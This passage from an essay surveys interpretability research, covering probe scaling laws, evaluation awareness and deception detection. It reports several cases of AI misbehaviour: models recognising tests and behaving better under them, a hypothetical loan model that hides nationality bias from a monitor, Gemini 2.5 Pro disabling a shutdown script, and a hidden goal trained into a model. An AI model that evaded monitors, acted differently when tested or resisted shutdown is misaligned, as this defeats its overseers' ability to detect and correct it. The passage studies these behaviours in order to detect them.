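The OLMo-3 curve was bound to fit because it has only two points. Larger models still had lower errors in all five families, but the rates in the last column vary too much to apply one family's rate to another.

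Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is a constant, 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on this task. With no labels the formula gives 0.5, the error of guessing, and as D grows the error approaches E(N). With 1,000 labels it gives 0.32 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.18 for one with 72 billion. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed 240.

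These results are what we'd expect if probes succeed because the network has learned good features. They contradict the noise-ceiling forecast, at least for true and false statements. Someone with a good encyclopedia could label nearly all such statements correctly, so the lowest possible error is close to zero, and the probes on small models had much higher error. A larger model has probably learned more of these facts, so its activations contain more information for a probe to use.

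The results came from two kinds of probe: logistic regression on the last token at a single layer, and Anthropic's all-layer probe. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simpler, single-layer probe was more accurate with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was more accurate above that. Laws fitted to the smaller models had predicted a crossing point of 9,300 labels.

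Other features of the study limit what it can predict. The six tasks come from only three sets of pairs. In the sycophancy task, a user states one of the true or false claims and an assistant agrees, while the tasks on jailbreaks and on malicious instructions hidden in documents reuse the harmful-request pairs. The test examples also came from the same sources as the training examples, so the laws don't cover distribution shift. The study's predictions of the error of the next larger model in a family were within 0.02 in 72% of cases, which is precise for an error of 0.20 but not for one of 0.06.

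### Whether more complex probes do better

If the network has already computed most of what a classifier needs, a complex classifier should do only a little better than a simple one on the same activations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks at recognising true medical statements. The neural networks raised the AUC by an average of 0.037, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and writing style. This gain is small, but it would be valuable if the AUC were already 0.95, and overlapping intervals don't prove that the two methods are equally good.

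*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) also found that small neural networks rarely did much better than linear probes at detecting false answers in Hindi, English and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. When one class had few examples, the networks sometimes did much worse, probably because they overfitted.

*PoolBench* (2026) sorted concepts by difficulty on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With either kind of probe, scores were nearly perfect for easy concepts and near chance for hard ones, which mostly involved syntax. *PoolBench* concludes that a more expressive probe wouldn't have detected the hard concepts. That goes a little too far, because a small neural network can fail to learn a pattern that is present in the activations. Training the network on artificial labels that depend on a known combination of activations would show whether it could have learned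 such a pattern.

A stronger test of the learned-features explanation would be to train linear and nonlinear probes with the same labels on every size of one model family, and see whether the gap between them closes as the models grow, as it did in image classification.

The third forecast, about unfamiliar text, has mixed support. In the medical study, the plain difference in means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.070 AUC on the writing style farthest from the textbook language used for training, apparently because logistic regression had adapted too closely to the textbooks. But unlike BM25, even the simplest probe gets its direction from labelled examples, and the choice of examples can matter a great deal. In the Hinglish study, when probes read the last token of the answer, those trained on Hindi had an AUC 0.03 to 0.05 higher on Hinglish than those trained on English. Probes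 can also fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

Learned features are therefore the explanation that best fits the evidence on probes. Unfair comparisons explain some of the early enthusiasm for rival tools. Rival tools tie with the probe on easy tasks where it already scores 0.999 because there is almost no room for improvement.

### A trend that depends on the prompts

Wu and Wei could measure a trend because they had reliable labels. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows how unstable such trends can be without reliable labels.

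*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used a difference-in-means direction to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and measured how far the AUC was from 0.5. By this measure, an AUC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, even though at 0.3 the direction points the wrong way. The researchers also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend.

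*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The probe's score rose and fell with size in Qwen 2.5 and declined with size in Gemma 2.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) offers a possible reason for the conflict. The wording of the contrasting prompts determined whether scores appeared to rise or fall with model size, and one experimental design could reproduce both published trends. Even a direction built to contain no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score, because the surface form of the test prompts revealed which ones were evaluations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises a similar concern about prompt layout, based on one 8-billion-parameter model.

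The published trends can't yet support a forecast in either direction. This doesn't show that larger models are worse at recognising tests, or that probes can't detect when they recognise one.

### Better probes can still fall behind

Even where probes clearly improve with model size, other monitors may improve faster. If a probe and another monitor start with equal errors, and each doubling of model size multiplies the probe's error by 0.86 and the other monitor's by 0.80, the probe's error will be about twice as high after ten doublings. Wu and Wei compared two linear probes with each other, so their results don't show how either probe will compare with a language model that reads the conversation.

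The low cost of probes is easier to forecast, and it doesn't require an analogy with other fields. A standard transformer with L layers and d activations per layer has about 12Ld² parameters, so processing a token takes about 24Ld² operations. A linear probe that reads every layer adds 2Ld. Its share of the cost is

2Ld / 24Ld² = 1 / (12d)

A probe takes about 1/49,000 of the compute of a layer with 4,096 activations, and about 1/197,000 with 16,384. This share falls as models get wider, but it also falls for slightly more complex probes.

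How developers use probes matters as well, because training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

### Questions without known answers

In the other fields, researchers score predictions against answers they eventually learn, such as whether a patient returned to hospital, whether judges marked a document as relevant, or what the next month's sales were. Detecting harmful requests is a similar task, so there is good reason to expect probes to remain useful for it. But interpretability researchers also want to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label and to find out what causes a model's behaviour.

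A probe's record on named concepts does not predict how well it will discover unnamed ones. An accurate probe can also mislead researchers about what causes a model's behavior. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes were no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained for reasoning. After the researchers removed the direction one probe had found, a newly trained probe could often still detect deception. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Because many directions reveal deception, a successful probe may not have found one that the model relies on.

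In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the directions dᵢ of a sparse autoencoder by |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely each direction aligns with the probe's weights w, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each direction. The top 100 directions in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

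The researchers then removed groups of directions from the activations and counted how many of the model's answers changed. On statements not used for the rankings, removing 28 directions high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers. Removing 28 high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%, and removing 28 random ones changed 1.0%. The difference between the first two figures is modest, though it was larger in the main experiment. A probe's weights contain some information about what drives the model's answers, but finding the cause requires intervening on the model.

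### Labels for beliefs and intentions

Researchers may be unable to get any reliable labels for some of the properties that matter most in capable models. For example, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

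One example is a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same in both cases, but only the first is strategic deception.

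Role-play causes another problem. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, and the model may treat this as an instruction to play a deceptive character. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer in another conversation may be sincere.

To infer what an animal believes, we usually rely on knowing what it wants. If a dog goes to the kitchen when nobody is there, we can guess that it believes there is food there, because we know dogs want food. We know much less about the goals of language models, and their apparent beliefs vary more with context.

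Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers can try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- They can use the model's written reasoning as a source of labels. This works when a model states its intention, but a detector trained and tested this way may only recognise stated intentions.
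- They can train a belief into a model. They then have to check that the model really holds it, which is the original problem again.
- They can study apparent deception in ordinary use, where a model's actions may reveal more. But there are also more possible explanations for what it does.
- They can train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on strategic deception. It might, but without examples nobody can tell.

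Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test situations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone labelling awareness from spontaneous comments would have concluded that it had fallen.

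Labels for intentions may be difficult but not impossible to obtain. Researchers can change what a model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes to match. For example, they could tell the loan model that nobody will check its summaries. If it then mentioned nationality openly, that would be evidence that it had used the critical language to avoid the monitor. Each label takes a lot of work to obtain this way, so a probe that needs 240 examples is more likely to be trained than one that needs 8,200.

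A lack of labels removes the probe's advantage in training, but it also makes every method harder to test, so it doesn't automatically favour the newer tools. Without labels, a sparse autoencoder can still find a direction that seems to represent deception, but researchers need examples of deception to confirm that it does.

### The pragmatic view

Neel Nanda and colleagues defend simple methods on practical grounds in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a problem with future AI, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only when those fail. The simple methods include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing.

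Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but they doubt it did.

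In another case, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its reasoning and traced this to confusion over conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. After they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to look at the activations, so a linear probe isn't always the simplest option.

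The case for trying simple methods first doesn't depend on the record of other fields, because anyone who does so will find out when those methods stop working. But this requires tasks that measure the right thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a poor benchmark and fail on strategic deception.

The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals favours methods that beat those baselines over methods that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues answer that a task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. The test was imperfect because the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously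 suspicious documents, so a good text search could find the goal.

### The ambitious view

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger lets a programmer examine the whole program as it runs and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

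On this view, a sparse autoencoder that loses to a linear probe may be an early version of a tool with a different purpose. How much the loss should count against the approach depends on how likely an early loss would be even if the approach would eventually succeed. Suppose someone gives the approach a 30% chance of success and assumes that an approach that will fail always loses the early comparison.

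| Chance that an approach that will succeed loses an early comparison | Belief in success after one loss | After five independent losses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 20% |
| 40% | 15% | 0.4% |

The first row is close to the ambitious view, and the second is closer to the position of Smith and colleagues, who changed course after their own negative result and several from other groups. Those results aren't fully independent, because many involve similar autoencoders on the same few models, so beliefs should change more slowly than the last column shows. Smith and colleagues also say it is very hard to tell whether a flaw in autoencoders is fundamental or fixable.

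Neural networks took about two decades to overtake Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition, so there is a precedent for patience. But this example has the same problem as the forecaster's list in 2011, because people remember the rivals that eventually won and forget those that kept losing. Christopher Potts gives further examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), including a method for examining image networks that helped its inventors find a better ImageNet classifier in 2013. These cases show that understanding can be useful later, but they don't show how often that happens.

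Gao proposes ways to measure progress, because the ambitious view would be hard to defend if nothing could count against it. In one, researchers explain in words when each feature is active, use only the explanations to predict the activations, and run the model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers use weaker measures.

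Gao reports progress on simpler problems. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the method may not work as well on ordinary ones. One commenter on the essay doubts that anyone could fully understand a capable model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person can keep in mind. They still want some researchers to pursue the approach, partly because its methods may be more likely to work on very different systems.

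The two camps are closer in practice than their goals suggest. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several, and still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for. The camps disagree mainly about time and what future systems will look like. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years, and give particular weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years. They expect the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models.

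If they are right about that similarity, linear probes should continue to benefit from the features that larger models learn. A different architecture could end this advantage. When Saurez and colleagues tested a nonlinear output step, a linear probe could sometimes recover little of even the model's own answers.
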